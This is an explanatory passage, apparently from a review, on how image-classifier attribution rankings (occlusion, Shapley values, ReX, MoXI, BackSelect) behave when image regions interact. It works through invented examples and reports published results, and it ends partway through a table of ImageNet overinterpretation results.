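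The method is also slow, averaging 23.6 seconds per ImageNet photograph with VGG, against 0.13 seconds for Integrated Gradients, according to the supplement to *H-Sets* (2026). Mehrotra and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work. Their experiments show that second derivatives can identify compact groups of pixels that affect accuracy, but they do not estimate how common or strong interactions tend to be.

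### How a cue's influence spreads through the layers

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) traces how information from one part of an image spreads to others inside ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It uses two datasets with known shortcuts. Waterbirds pairs types of bird with land or water backgrounds, and the background is the cue to remove. In UrbanCars, the cues to remove are the background and an object that tends to appear with the car.

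For each image, they made a copy without the cue and ran both versions through the network. At a chosen layer, they took the activity at the cue's location in the original run and replaced it with the activity at the same location in the cue-free run. They then let the rest of the network finish and compared the class's logit with the logits from the two intact runs:

withdrawability = (original logit − logit after the replacement) / (original logit − cue-free logit)

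Withdrawability is near 1 when replacing the activity at the cue's own location removes nearly all of the cue's effect, and near 0 when the effect persists elsewhere. Wang and Lu call it lock-in when withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. They also measured locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's location.

| Dataset and network | Locality fell before withdrawability | Images and cues with stable lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
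|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% of the layers |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

In most cases, the cue's information first spread to other locations while its original location still controlled the effect, and the original location lost that control a little past the middle of the network. To check that lock-in wasn't just a product of the threshold, Wang and Lu tested which layer was best for correcting the prediction. The best layer came before lock-in in 83 to 91 per cent of the examples. On the group of images where the classifier did worst, accuracy was 6 to 9 points lower when the correction came after lock-in.

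The subtitle of the study, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to removal inside the network. The study defines a cue's effect as the change in the logit when the cue disappears from the image itself, so it doesn't imply that a region of a photograph keeps its influence after being covered. Spreading evidence across locations makes long-range interaction possible, whereas BagNet's small windows rule it out, but spreading can occur without interaction. A network could copy evidence from the background to every location and then simply add it up, in which case the background and the bird would not interact.

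It also affects how to interpret a heatmap from a late layer. Grad-CAM takes its scores from the last convolutional layer, well past the typical depth of lock-in in ResNet-50, so a high score over the bird may partly reflect the water behind it.

In vision transformers, information can also spread in the other direction, from the object to the background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scores each patch by how closely its features match the CLS token, an extra element that gathers information from the patches for the final prediction. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background. Masking the highest-scoring patches in the input image, up to 70 per cent of them, didn't reduce accuracy on ImageNet and slightly raised it for ViT-B/16. Masking the same share of low-scoring patches lowered accuracy by up to 60 per cent.

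*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* suggests that information about the object had moved into the background patches. Those patches then resemble the class summary even though the evidence came from elsewhere. The experiment measures accuracy over many images and does not measure the interaction between any pair of regions, but it shows that scores taken from inside a transformer on the full image can rank regions in almost the reverse order of how much the model depends on them.

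### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

In another experiment, by contrast, the order of importance stayed the same. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed types of feature across the whole image instead of removing regions. They suppressed shape by cutting the image into square tiles and shuffling them, texture by smoothing away fine detail while keeping the edges, and colour by converting the image to grey.

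The first experiment used 800 photographs in 16 categories. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 28 per cent of its original accuracy when the tiles of a 6 by 6 grid were shuffled, 80 per cent when texture was removed and 92 per cent when colour was removed. A vision transformer kept 64, 92 and 98 per cent respectively. Shuffling reduced accuracy the most and removing colour the least in both networks, but the transformer was much less sensitive to shuffling.

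ResNet50's fall to 28 per cent with the 6 by 6 grid could happen without any dependence between distant regions, because shuffling tiles this small also destroys local evidence. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, and barely 2 per cent of possible 33-pixel windows would fit inside one without crossing a cut, so even BagNet would have little intact evidence left. With a 3 by 3 grid, whose tiles are about 75 pixels wide, the same ResNet50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy.

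Burgert and colleagues then suppressed two types of feature at a time, using several collections of natural photographs and a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. Relative accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained and close to zero when only colour remained. Suppressing one type at a time had ranked the features in the same order, and they conclude that the relative importance of the features stays stable.

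The experiment could have come out differently. In the partial-overlap bird, the branch ranks above the wing when regions are ranked by single drops, but below it when they are ranked by their scores on their own. In the example where the head and the wing count only together, the branch has the smallest drop but is the only region with any score on its own. The experiment would have shown a similar reversal among shape, texture and colour.

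Features can interact even when their order stays stable. An interaction changes the effects of both members of a pair by the same amount, so in the partial overlap the head stays 1 point ahead of the wing. The ranking changes only because the branch, which isn't part of the pair, has a drop close to theirs. Such changes are much more likely among 49 patches with many small, similar drops than among three types of feature with widely spaced effects.

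Suppressing a feature type also removes all its copies at once. If the exact-duplicate bird's 8 points depend on the shape of the head or the wing, whichever is visible, and the branch's 2 points depend on its colour, then suppressing shape everywhere lowers the score by 8 points and suppressing colour lowers it by 2, in either order. But removing the wing lowers the score by 0 points while the head is visible and by 8 once the head has been removed. The same classifier is therefore perfectly stable across feature types but unstable across regions of the same picture.

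The two kinds of result also differ in what they average. Burgert and colleagues report accuracy over whole datasets, where opposite changes in different images can cancel out. Texture mattered more than colour in 77.6 per cent of ImageNet classes, but not in the rest. The order also varied with the type of image, with medical classifiers relying more on colour and classifiers for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

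## Why can a ranking computed once on the full image mislead?

A single-pass score measures a region's effect in contexts chosen in advance, but each removal creates a new context. If regions interact, removing one can change the effects of the rest. A region whose effect grows more than the others' can overtake them in importance, and the original ranking then gives the wrong region to remove next.

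A ranking computed once on the full image can mislead even when its scores are accurate. An occlusion ranking always gets the first removal right, because it puts first the region whose removal from the full image lowers the score most. Errors can begin with the second removal, because the remaining scores were measured with the first region still in place.

### Two orders for the same bird

Occlusion ranks the regions of the partial-overlap bird in the order H, B, W. Removing the head leaves a score of 6.5, and removing the branch next, as the ranking dictates, leaves 5. But once the head is gone, the wing's drop is 5, so measuring the drops again would lead to removing the wing instead of the branch, which leaves only 1.5.

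| Order | Score after each removal | Score after each insertion |
|---|---|---|
| H, B, W (occlusion) | 6.5, 5, 0 | 6, 7.5, 8.5 |
| H, W, B (recomputed) | 6.5, 1.5, 0 | 6, 7, 8.5 |

Deleting the parts in the order H, W, B lowers this bird's score faster than any other order. The best insertion order is H, B, W. Once the head is visible, the branch adds 1.5 and the wing only 1, because the wing mostly repeats evidence the head already supplies. So no fixed order is best on both tests.

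Occlusion works by removing regions, yet here it finds the best insertion order and misses the best deletion order. Almost nothing is visible late in a deletion, so a good deletion order ends with the region that scores lowest on its own, which is the branch at 1.5. A good insertion order ends with the region that adds least to a nearly complete image, because almost everything is visible by then. Occlusion measures exactly this quantity, and it is lowest for the wing, at 1.

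### When a single pass is enough

If the score is additive, each feature's drop stays the same whatever else is visible, and one ranking is best for both tests. The order can also stay the same when there is some interaction. If the head and the wing had an interaction of −0.4 instead of −4, removing the head would raise the wing's drop only from 1 to 1.4, and the branch, with a drop of 1.5, would still rank second.

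In general, removing region k changes the drop of region i by the interaction of i and k, with the sign reversed. Region j overtakes region i when

(interaction of i and k) − (interaction of j and k) > drop of i − drop of j

with all four quantities measured before k goes. For the branch and the wing, the left side is 0 − (−4) = 4 and the right side is 0.5.

Small interactions can add up over a long sequence of removals. If no interaction is larger than 0.01 in size, each removal can narrow the gap between two patches' drops by at most 0.02, so a patch that leads another by 0.5 is certain to stay ahead for 24 removals. This is the worst case, and in practice many of the changes would cancel out. But a 14 by 14 grid has 196 patches to remove, and patches next to each other in a ranking often differ by very little.

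Large interactions don't always change the order. Suppose each region adds a fixed amount to a total, and the target score rises with that total along a curve. The regions interact wherever the curve bends, sometimes strongly. But whichever other regions are hidden, hiding the region that contributes more to the total also lowers the score more, so the order never changes. A two-class probability behaves this way if the target logit is additive and the other class's logit is constant. The softmax curve can then create redundancy and synergy without making a single-pass ranking wrong. Reversals come from uneven interaction, where some regions have a substitute or a partner in the image and others do not.

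### Averaging over contexts

A defender of single-pass rankings can reply that the problem is occlusion, which measures importance in only one context. A single number can account for many contexts, and the Shapley value accounts for all of them.

In the partial-overlap bird, the wing adds 5 when the head is hidden and 1 when it is visible. The head comes before the wing in half of all random orders, so the wing's Shapley value is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. By the same reasoning, the head gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and the branch gets 1.5 because its contribution never changes. The resulting order, H, W, B, is the best deletion order, so Shapley values improve on occlusion here without recomputation. As an insertion order, though, it gives 7 at the second step, while H, B, W gives 7.5.

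A deeper limit is that averaging can't distinguish the other two birds, because the head averages 4 in both. In the exact duplicate, the head adds 8 while the wing is hidden and 0 while it is visible. In the example where the parts count only together, the head adds 0 while the wing is hidden and 8 while it is visible.

| | Exact duplicate | Only together |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of H, W and B | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 2 |
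| Interaction of H and W | −8 | +8 |
| Best deletion order | H, W, B (leaves 10, 2, 0) | H, B, W (leaves 2, 0, 0) |
| Best insertion order | H, B, W (gives 8, 10, 10) | H, W, B (gives 0, 8, 10) |

The head and the wing are interchangeable in all four orders, but the branch has a fixed place in each. For deletion, it belongs last when the head and wing are exact duplicates and second when they count only together. For insertion, these positions are reversed. Since the two birds have identical Shapley values, no rule that derives an order from those values alone can be right for both. The sign of the interaction would determine the right order, but averaging has removed it.

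The Shapley value is still a valid way to share out a score. Giving the head and the wing 4 points each is a reasonable division in both birds, but fair shares don't necessarily provide a good removal order.

### Causal responsibility

Another way to allow for many contexts is to look for the one in which a region matters most directly. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, do this with a measure from the theory of causation called the degree of responsibility. A pixel is a cause of the classification if there is some set of other pixels, called a witness, that meets two conditions. Hiding the witness, or any part of it, must leave the class unchanged, and hiding the pixel as well must change the class. If the smallest witness has k members, then

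responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

A pixel has a responsibility of 1 if removing it alone changes the class, since it needs no witness. If it becomes decisive only after one other pixel is removed, its responsibility is 1/2. If no witness exists for it, its responsibility is 0. The same definition applies to regions.

In the exact-duplicate case, suppose the classifier outputs "bird" whenever the score is at least 5. Hiding the wing leaves a score of 10, and hiding the head as well leaves 2, so the wing is a witness for the head and k is 1. The head and the wing each have a responsibility of 1/2. The branch has none, because removing it with only the head or only the wing hidden still leaves 8, and hiding both already changes the class. Occlusion ranked the branch first and gave the head and the wing zero, so responsibility corrects occlusion's most serious error on this bird.

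In the image where the head and the wing count only together, hiding either one leaves 2 points and changes the class, so each has a responsibility of 1. The branch again has 0. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two birds, which the Shapley value could not do. But it still ranks the parts in the same order in both images, with the branch last, so the order alone cannot distinguish them. Responsibility also depends on the threshold. The branch adds 2 points in every context but has zero responsibility because those points never decide the class.

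A version of the work that appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026 replaces this measure with "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the region. When the head and the wing are exact duplicates, either one alone is enough, so each scores 1. When they count only together, the smallest such set has two members, so each scores 1/2. The two definitions give opposite answers about which bird has the more important head because the older score is higher for regions that are harder to do without, while the newer score is higher for regions that need fewer others to form a sufficient set.

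### How ReX estimates responsibility

Finding the exact responsibility of every pixel would mean checking an exponential number of subsets. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable, and their tool, ReX, approximates it by working from large regions to small ones:

1. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on their combinations, of which there are 15 including the full image.
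2. It uses the combinations that keep the original class to give each rectangle a responsibility.
3. It divides the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one intact while it divides the other, then swaps them.
4. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility, and shares each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
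5. It repeats the whole process from other random divisions, 20 times by default, and averages the results.

The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels. ReX then ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank image in that order until the classifier outputs the original class again. The pixels added by then form its explanation. ReX tests many partly covered images to produce the ranking, but it doesn't update the ranking as it adds pixels, so the ranking is still single-pass.

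The search assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. This could fail if an important pixel had only unimportant neighbours, but Chockler and colleagues report that they did not encounter such a case. A different difficulty is that averaging can lower the rank of pixels that lead to a second explanation. In their image of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, the map had a peak on either side of the person after a few divisions. By the hundredth, the rear tyre dominated. The other peak was still there, and a second explanation could be found from it, but its pixels had fallen in the ranking.

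On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, ReX needed an average of 3.3 per cent of the image to recover the class, compared with 4.9 per cent for pixels taken in Grad-CAM's order and 10.3 per cent in RISE's. With a vision transformer, the figures rose to 17 per cent for ReX, 63 for Grad-CAM and 34 for RISE. ReX took about 4 seconds to make a map and about 6 in total, including extracting the explanation. Grad-CAM produced its map almost instantly.

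ReX did less well on deletion. With each curve divided by the classifier's confidence on the full image, its deletion area for ResNet50 was 0.34, better than Grad-CAM's 0.41 but worse than the 0.10 of GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. Chockler and colleagues reply that a high deletion curve need not mean a poor ranking. A photograph of a starfish had a very good insertion area of 0.97 and an apparently poor deletion area of 0.32. Its map had four separate peaks, each of which led to a different set of pixels that was enough for "starfish", so the score stayed high because the classifier could still use other evidence.

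The invented birds support part of this reply. After one removal, even the best deletion order leaves 10 when the parts are exact duplicates, but 2 when they count only together. Deletion areas from different images therefore reflect the redundancy in each image as well as the quality of the ranking. But redundancy can't explain why GradientSHAP's curve fell faster than ReX's, because both methods ran on the same photographs. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a low curve requires almost random deletion after the first sufficient set, which breaks up the remaining evidence. Deleting pixels scattered over the whole picture would do this. If that is the reason, the low figure is due more to the pattern of the damage than to a better order of importance.

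### Orders that include interactions

A comparison on ImageNet suggests that the choice of order matters a great deal in real photographs. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, present a method called MoXI. For the insertion test, it starts with no patches visible and at each step adds the one that gives the classifier the most confidence in the class. If S is the set of patches already visible and b is a candidate, the gain from adding b is

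v(S + b) − v(S) = [v(b) − v(∅)] + interaction of S and b

where the interaction treats S as if it were a single region. The first term is what b is worth by itself, and the second corrects for what the visible patches already supply. With the head of the partial-overlap bird visible, the wing's gain is 5 − 4 = 1 and the branch's is 1.5 + 0 = 1.5, so MoXI adds the branch. For the deletion test, it starts from the full image and removes the patch whose absence lowers the confidence most, given the patches already gone.

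Sumiyasu and colleagues first tried this on a task with built-in redundancy. They placed four handwritten digits in a 2 by 2 grid and trained a network to add up the distinct digits, so the answer for 8, 8, 5 and 4 is 17. Every test image contained its largest digit twice. A ranking by separate scores tends to pick both copies first, although the second adds nothing to the sum. MoXI gave higher accuracy than the Shapley ranking when two or three of the four digits were visible. They designed the test to favour a method that uses interactions, so it confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence about photographs.

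The ImageNet experiment used 1,000 photographs, one per class, that a small vision transformer called ViT-T classified correctly. Each photograph was divided into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. Because ViT-T is a transformer, the experiment could remove patches by dropping them from the input, without painting over them. It then measured the share of photographs that the model still classified correctly.

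| Ranking | Accuracy with 4% of the image visible | Accuracy with 10% of the image hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% | 16% |
| Shapley values | 25% | not stated |
| Attention rollout | 4% | about 79% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | about 79% |

Eight patches chosen together, about four per cent of the image, were enough to classify nine photographs in ten, while the eight with the highest Shapley values were enough for only one in four. Sumiyasu and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since patches that score highly on their own often carry similar information. They found the same pattern with DeiT-T, another small transformer, and with ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

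MoXI's pictures resemble the partial-overlap bird. In a photograph of a duck on the sea, its insertion order included patches of both the sea and the duck, but its deletion order included only the duck. Once part of the duck is visible, a patch of sea adds more than another patch of duck, just as the branch adds more than the wing. To destroy the evidence, however, the remaining patches of duck have to be removed first.

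Several features of the comparison favour MoXI. It used separate orders for insertion and deletion, whereas Grad-CAM, attention rollout and the Shapley values each used one order for both. Its rule for choosing a patch is also very close to the quantity that the curves measure. The Shapley values were estimated from only 200 sampled contexts, which is few for 196 patches, so sampling error may explain some of their lower performance. Comparing MoXI with a version that lacks the interaction term, and so scores each patch on its own, is a fairer test of what interactions contribute. That version also did worse than the full method.

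The 90 per cent figure should also be read with care. The extended version of *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) notes that the correct class can rank first while its probability is still very low, and that the prediction may then switch between classes as more patches appear. The software therefore lets users set a minimum confidence.

In that version, the experimenters also tried covering the patches on the deletion list with one of 19 common types of corruption, such as fog, noise or blur, instead of dropping them. MoXI's order still lowered accuracy fastest, so its lead doesn't depend on dropping patches. Attention rollout did slightly better only for adversarial noise, a small change to the pixels computed to mislead the network.

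Stopping the search early keeps the computation modest. A complete ranking of 196 patches takes up to 19,306 runs of the classifier, because each step tests every remaining patch. The median photograph needed 6 insertions to reach the right class and 10 deletions to lose it, which take about 1,200 and 1,900 runs.

| Method | Average time per photograph |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.02 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 s |
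| MoXI, insertion | 0.60 s |
| MoXI, deletion | 1.34 s |
| Shapley values, sampled | 17.9 s |

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* describes MoXI as about 30 times faster than the Shapley estimate, but MoXI's search stops after a few patches, while the Shapley estimate scores all 196. For deletion, MoXI is 13 times faster.

MoXI had more mixed results in a later test by other researchers. Mehrotra and colleagues evaluated it on ImageNet and on bird photographs with the same test they used for H-Sets, in which higher scores are better.

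| Network | ImageNet: MoXI | ImageNet: Integrated Gradients | Birds: MoXI | Birds: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| MobileNet | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

MoXI beat Integrated Gradients in four of the eight comparisons and lost in the other four. It may have been at a disadvantage because it scores whole patches, while Integrated Gradients scores single pixels. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect a ranking that includes interactions to win on every network and by every measure.

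### What a fixed ranking does to the curves

Researchers usually judge rankings with deletion and insertion curves, but these curves can also mislead if a region's importance depends on what else is visible. In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) argue that a curve built from one fixed ranking tests each region in only one context. On an insertion curve, a region appears only after everything ranked above it, so the curve can't show whether the region would contribute much more or less alongside other regions.

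Their example is a small photograph of a ship. If only two pixels can be visible, one of sky and one of water are more informative than any two from the ship, because two pixels of hull could belong to almost anything. If 64 pixels can be visible, taking them all from the ship is better, since they are just enough to draw its outline. Once 62 pixels of the ship are visible, two more from the ship add more information than one of sky and one of water.

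The ship example is a thought experiment about how much pixels reveal of the class across many pictures, rather than one classifier's score on one picture. But the same reasoning applies to scores, and to rankings recomputed at every step as well as single-pass ones. Any ranking forms its larger sets by adding pixels to its smaller ones. Since the best pair of pixels isn't part of the best set of 64, no ranking can have the best pair as its top two and the best 64 as its top 64.

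Qin and colleagues use the same photograph to explain why removing the most relevant regions first and removing the least relevant first can favour different methods. Suppose one method gives high scores to pixels scattered over the whole picture and another to a solid block that covers the ship. Removing the high-scoring pixels destroys the ship under the second method but leaves a recognisable picture under the first, so the second looks better. Keeping only those pixels loses the entire sky under the second method but keeps a sample of everything under the first, so the first looks better. They regard this disagreement as unavoidable whenever regions share information, even with a better way of filling in the missing pixels.

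They propose testing groups of regions instead of ranking them. The user fixes the number and size of the regions, and a method selects that many. The test then measures the classifier's accuracy with only the selected regions and with only the rest. A good selection gives high accuracy in the first case and low accuracy in the second. For two regions of the partial-overlap bird, the head and the branch score 7.5 and the remaining regions score 5, while the head and the wing score 7 and the remaining regions score only 1.5. The head and the branch are better by half a point on insertion alone. Subtracting the remaining regions' score makes the head and the wing better, with a difference of 5.5 against 2.5.

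Measuring accuracy on both the selected and the omitted parts of an image can also reveal redundancy. Qin and colleagues studied a handwritten-digit classifier with an accuracy of 93 per cent. They divided each image into 49 squares and ranked them with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one image. The 24 highest-ranked squares gave an accuracy of 83 per cent, and the remaining 25 still gave 76 per cent. An insertion test would have measured only the accuracy on the selected squares, making the selection look nearly complete.

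In these measurements, a trained network first reconstructed a whole digit from the visible squares, so part of the accuracy may come from how well that network fills in the hidden squares. The group test also requires users to choose how many regions an explanation should contain before identifying them, because it evaluates a selection at one chosen size, and a different size may need a different selection.

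## How do methods recompute importance after each removal?

After each removal, these methods measure again how much the classifier's score drops when each remaining region is removed, and use the new values to choose the next region. The classifier stays the same throughout, and only the image changes. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers use it to pick a small set of variables for a model.

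### Recursive feature elimination

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, wanted to tell types of tissue apart from the activity of a few genes. They had measurements of thousands of genes but only a few dozen patients. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each gene's activity by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Recursive feature elimination repeats three steps:

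1. Train the classifier on the genes that remain.
2. Score each gene by the square of its weight.
3. Remove the gene with the lowest score.

Guyon and colleagues argued that a score for removing one feature at a time is a poor guide when several must be removed. They also warned that the genes left at the end may not be the most relevant individually, because they are a good choice only as a set. Recomputing makes no difference if the score is each gene's correlation with the diagnosis, since that correlation doesn't depend on the other genes.

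For leukaemia, the method found two genes that were enough to classify each patient correctly when that patient was left out of the training data. The baseline needed 64 genes for its best result, which had one error. For colon cancer, the method reached 98 per cent accuracy with four genes, compared with 86 per cent for the baseline. The baseline also scored genes differently, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of recomputing importance.

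*An Empirical Study of Feature Selection Granularity* (Rajabinasab and Zimek, 2026) isolates the effect of recomputing importance by running five standard scoring methods both once and recursively on 28 datasets. The recursive version was almost always more accurate, though its advantage was less consistent when the selected features were used for clustering. The two versions disagreed most about the top 5 per cent of features. The study contains little evidence about images, because most of the datasets are tables with 20 to 240 features. The exceptions are one set of pixel values from handwritten digits and an illustration based on photographs of objects.

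Both studies also fit a new model after each removal. A linear classifier with fixed weights is additive, so recomputing its importance scores would change nothing. The scores in recursive feature elimination change because refitting changes the weights, while those in a fixed image classifier change because the image regions interact.

### The removal loop

For a fixed classifier, the loop is short:

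```
S = all regions
order = empty list
while S is not empty:
    for each region i in S:
        drop[i] = v(S) − v(S without i)
    choose the i with the largest drop    (most important first)
        or the i with the smallest drop   (least important first)
    take i out of S and add it to the end of order
```

A method can remove the most important region first, which ranks the regions from most to least important, or remove the least important first, which ranks them in reverse and puts the last region left at the top. The two rankings can differ, as the three invented birds show. In this table, the head is removed before the wing whenever their drops are equal.

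| | Largest drop first | Smallest drop first, read backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | H, W, B | H, B, W |
| Exact duplicate | B, H, W | W, B, H |
| Only together | H, B, W | W, H, B |

Since the head and the wing are interchangeable in the last two birds, every order in the right-hand column is a best insertion order. In the left-hand column, the first and third are best deletion orders, but the second isn't. On the full image of the exact duplicate, removing the head or the wing doesn't lower the score, so the loop removes the branch first and leaves scores of 8, 8 and 0. The best order, H, W, B, leaves 10, 2 and 0. The loop is a greedy search, so it takes whichever single step looks best at the time and never revises it. It doesn't take into account that removing the head, which doesn't lower the score at first, would make the wing worth 8 points.

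The first pass through the loop runs the classifier n times, the second n − 1 times, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 runs, plus one for the untouched image.

| Regions | Number | Runs for an occlusion ranking | Runs for the removal loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 50 | 51 | 1,275 |
| Patches in a 14 by 14 grid | 196 | 197 | 19,306 |
| Pixels of a 32 by 32 image | 1,024 | 1,025 | 524,800 |
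| Pixels of a 224 by 224 image | 50,176 | 50,177 | about 1.26 billion |

On a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second, 50 segments would take just over a second, while the pixels of the larger image would take about 15 days. The runs within one pass don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once, but each pass can start only after the previous one finishes.

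Following a fixed ranking takes far less computation than recomputing importance after each removal. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests rankings by removing pixels from least to most relevant, running the classifier at only 128 points in the process, regardless of image size.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, used the loop to find small parts of an input that are enough for a decision. Such a part, which they call a sufficient input subset, is a sufficient set with no feature to spare. For images the features are pixels, and masking a pixel usually means setting it to its average value over the data. Their method has three parts:

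1. BackSelect masks the feature whose loss lowers the score least, scores the remaining features again, and continues until it has masked everything.
2. FindSIS starts from the fully masked input and restores features in reverse order, beginning with the last survivor, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are one sufficient input subset.
3. SIScollection masks that subset permanently and repeats the first two parts on the features that remain. It stops when they no longer reach the threshold together.

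Take the exact-duplicate bird with a threshold of 5.

| Visible regions | Score | Drop of H | Drop of W | Drop of B | Masked next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, W and B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | H (tied with W) |
| W and B | 10 | | 8 | 2 | B |
| W | 8 | | 8 | | W |

The wing is the last region left. Restoring it alone gives a score of 8, which is above the threshold, so the first subset is the wing. With the wing permanently masked, the head and the branch together still score 10. Removing the branch lowers the score by 2, while removing the head lowers it by 8, so the method removes the branch first and the second subset is the head alone. With the head masked too, the branch scores only 2, and the search ends. If the tie had been broken the other way, the method would have found the head first and the wing second.

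Ranking the parts only once, by how much the score drops when each is removed from the full image, gives a worse answer. Removing the branch lowers the score by 2 and removing any other part lowers it by 0, so the branch comes first. The branch alone scores 2, which isn't enough, and adding the head brings the score to 10. The resulting set contains both, although the head alone would have been enough.

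Carter and colleagues made the same comparison on real data, using a network that predicts how favourably a beer review describes the aroma. The median sufficient subset contained 3.9 per cent of the review's text with BackSelect's order, 5.1 per cent when words were ranked once by the drop each caused when removed alone, and 7.7 per cent with Integrated Gradients scores. The words chosen by the fixed single-drop ranking caused larger individual drops than BackSelect's (a median of 0.021 against 0.011), yet more of them were needed. This would happen if several strong words repeated the same evidence. BackSelect searches for short subsets, so its lead is unsurprising, but the gap between 3.9 and 5.1 per cent gives some idea of how much a fixed order loses.

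Another test used 422 networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA and compared each method's subsets with known binding patterns from a biological database. BackSelect's subsets were closer to those patterns than the other methods' subsets were.

The method may not find the smallest sufficient subset, because its loop checks only one set of each size. Carter and colleagues do prove that masking any one member of a subset it finds lowers the score below the threshold, and that no smaller set the loop checked was sufficient.

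BackSelect keeps masking pixels until the image is blank, because the score can rise above the threshold again after falling below it. In one handwritten 9, the probability fell below the threshold of 0.7 while many pixels were still visible, then rose above it again as more were masked. Stopping at the first crossing would have produced a much larger subset.

The subsets can also reveal the sign of an interaction. When the head and the wing count only together, the method masks the branch first and finds one subset containing both parts. When the parts are exact duplicates, it finds two subsets with one part each. The Shapley values are identical in both cases, so the subsets show a difference that averaging hides. Carter and colleagues prove this more generally for a score based on several separate pieces of evidence, each strong enough alone. The method returns the pieces one by one if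 the score is the largest of them, and all together as a single subset if it is the smallest.

### Batched Gradient SIS

A 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet photograph has 89,401 features, and the original loop would need about 4 billion model runs to find one subset. Carter, Jain and colleagues replaced the loop with a faster approximation, Batched Gradient SIS, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020).

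The method gives each pixel a mask value of 0 if it is visible and 1 if it is hidden. A single backward pass computes the gradient, which is how the class probability would change if each mask value rose slightly. The method then hides the 100 pixels with the highest gradient values, because hiding them should raise the probability most or lower it least, and recomputes the gradient on the new image. A photograph takes about 900 of these steps. Carter and colleagues processed 32 photographs in one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

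Batched Gradient SIS makes two approximations. It uses a gradient, which reflects only tiny changes, to predict the effect of hiding a pixel completely, and it ignores interactions among the 100 pixels it hides together. If it hid two regions at a time in the exact-duplicate bird example, it would hide the head and the wing first because both have a drop of 0, leaving only the branch. Restoring the batches in reverse order gives 2 for the branch and then 10 for all three regions, so the "sufficient subset" would be the whole image. Each subset the method finds is still sufficient, because it checks the subset with the classifier, but the subset may be larger than necessary.

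Carter and colleagues noticed that the most salient pixels of an ImageNet photograph were often among the first their method removed. This may be weaker evidence against single-pass rankings than it seems. If saliency means the size of the gradient regardless of its sign, the method itself produces part of the pattern, because it starts by removing pixels whose loss should raise the probability, and those can have large gradients too.

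### Overinterpretation

The researchers used these methods to look for a fault they call overinterpretation, in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They began with CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they ran the original BackSelect, kept the 5 per cent of pixels that remained longest (about 51), and set the rest to zero. They gave these images to the same classifier they had used to select the pixels.

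| Network | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on the chosen 5% | Accuracy on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full images. The smallest sets that kept the probability at 0.99 were even smaller, averaging 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the image.

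People found these images very hard to classify. Four volunteers each labelled 100 images at three levels of masking and got 19 per cent right with 5 per cent of the pixels, 40 per cent with 30 per cent of the pixels, and 68 per cent with half. Human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images is about 94 per cent.

The selected pixels were specific to the network used to select them. When the researchers gave one ResNet18's pixels to a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 25.8 per cent. A set of pixels can be enough for a prediction even if the classifier did not rely on it when the whole image was visible. A search that tests half a million masked versions of an image has many chances to find such a set.

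Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels nevertheless contain real patterns from the dataset. They trained new networks on only the chosen 5 per cent of each training image, and these reached 92 to 95 per cent accuracy on test images masked in the same way. However, BackSelect chose the pixels in each test image to support the first network's prediction, so the choice of pixels could itself reveal that prediction, and the new networks may have learned to use it. Consistent with this, a ResNet20 trained and tested on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9 per cent, which is better than a ResNet20 does on full images and almost exactly what the ResNet18 scored.

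On ImageNet, they kept 10 per cent of the pixels and used Batched Gradient SIS.

| Network and images | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
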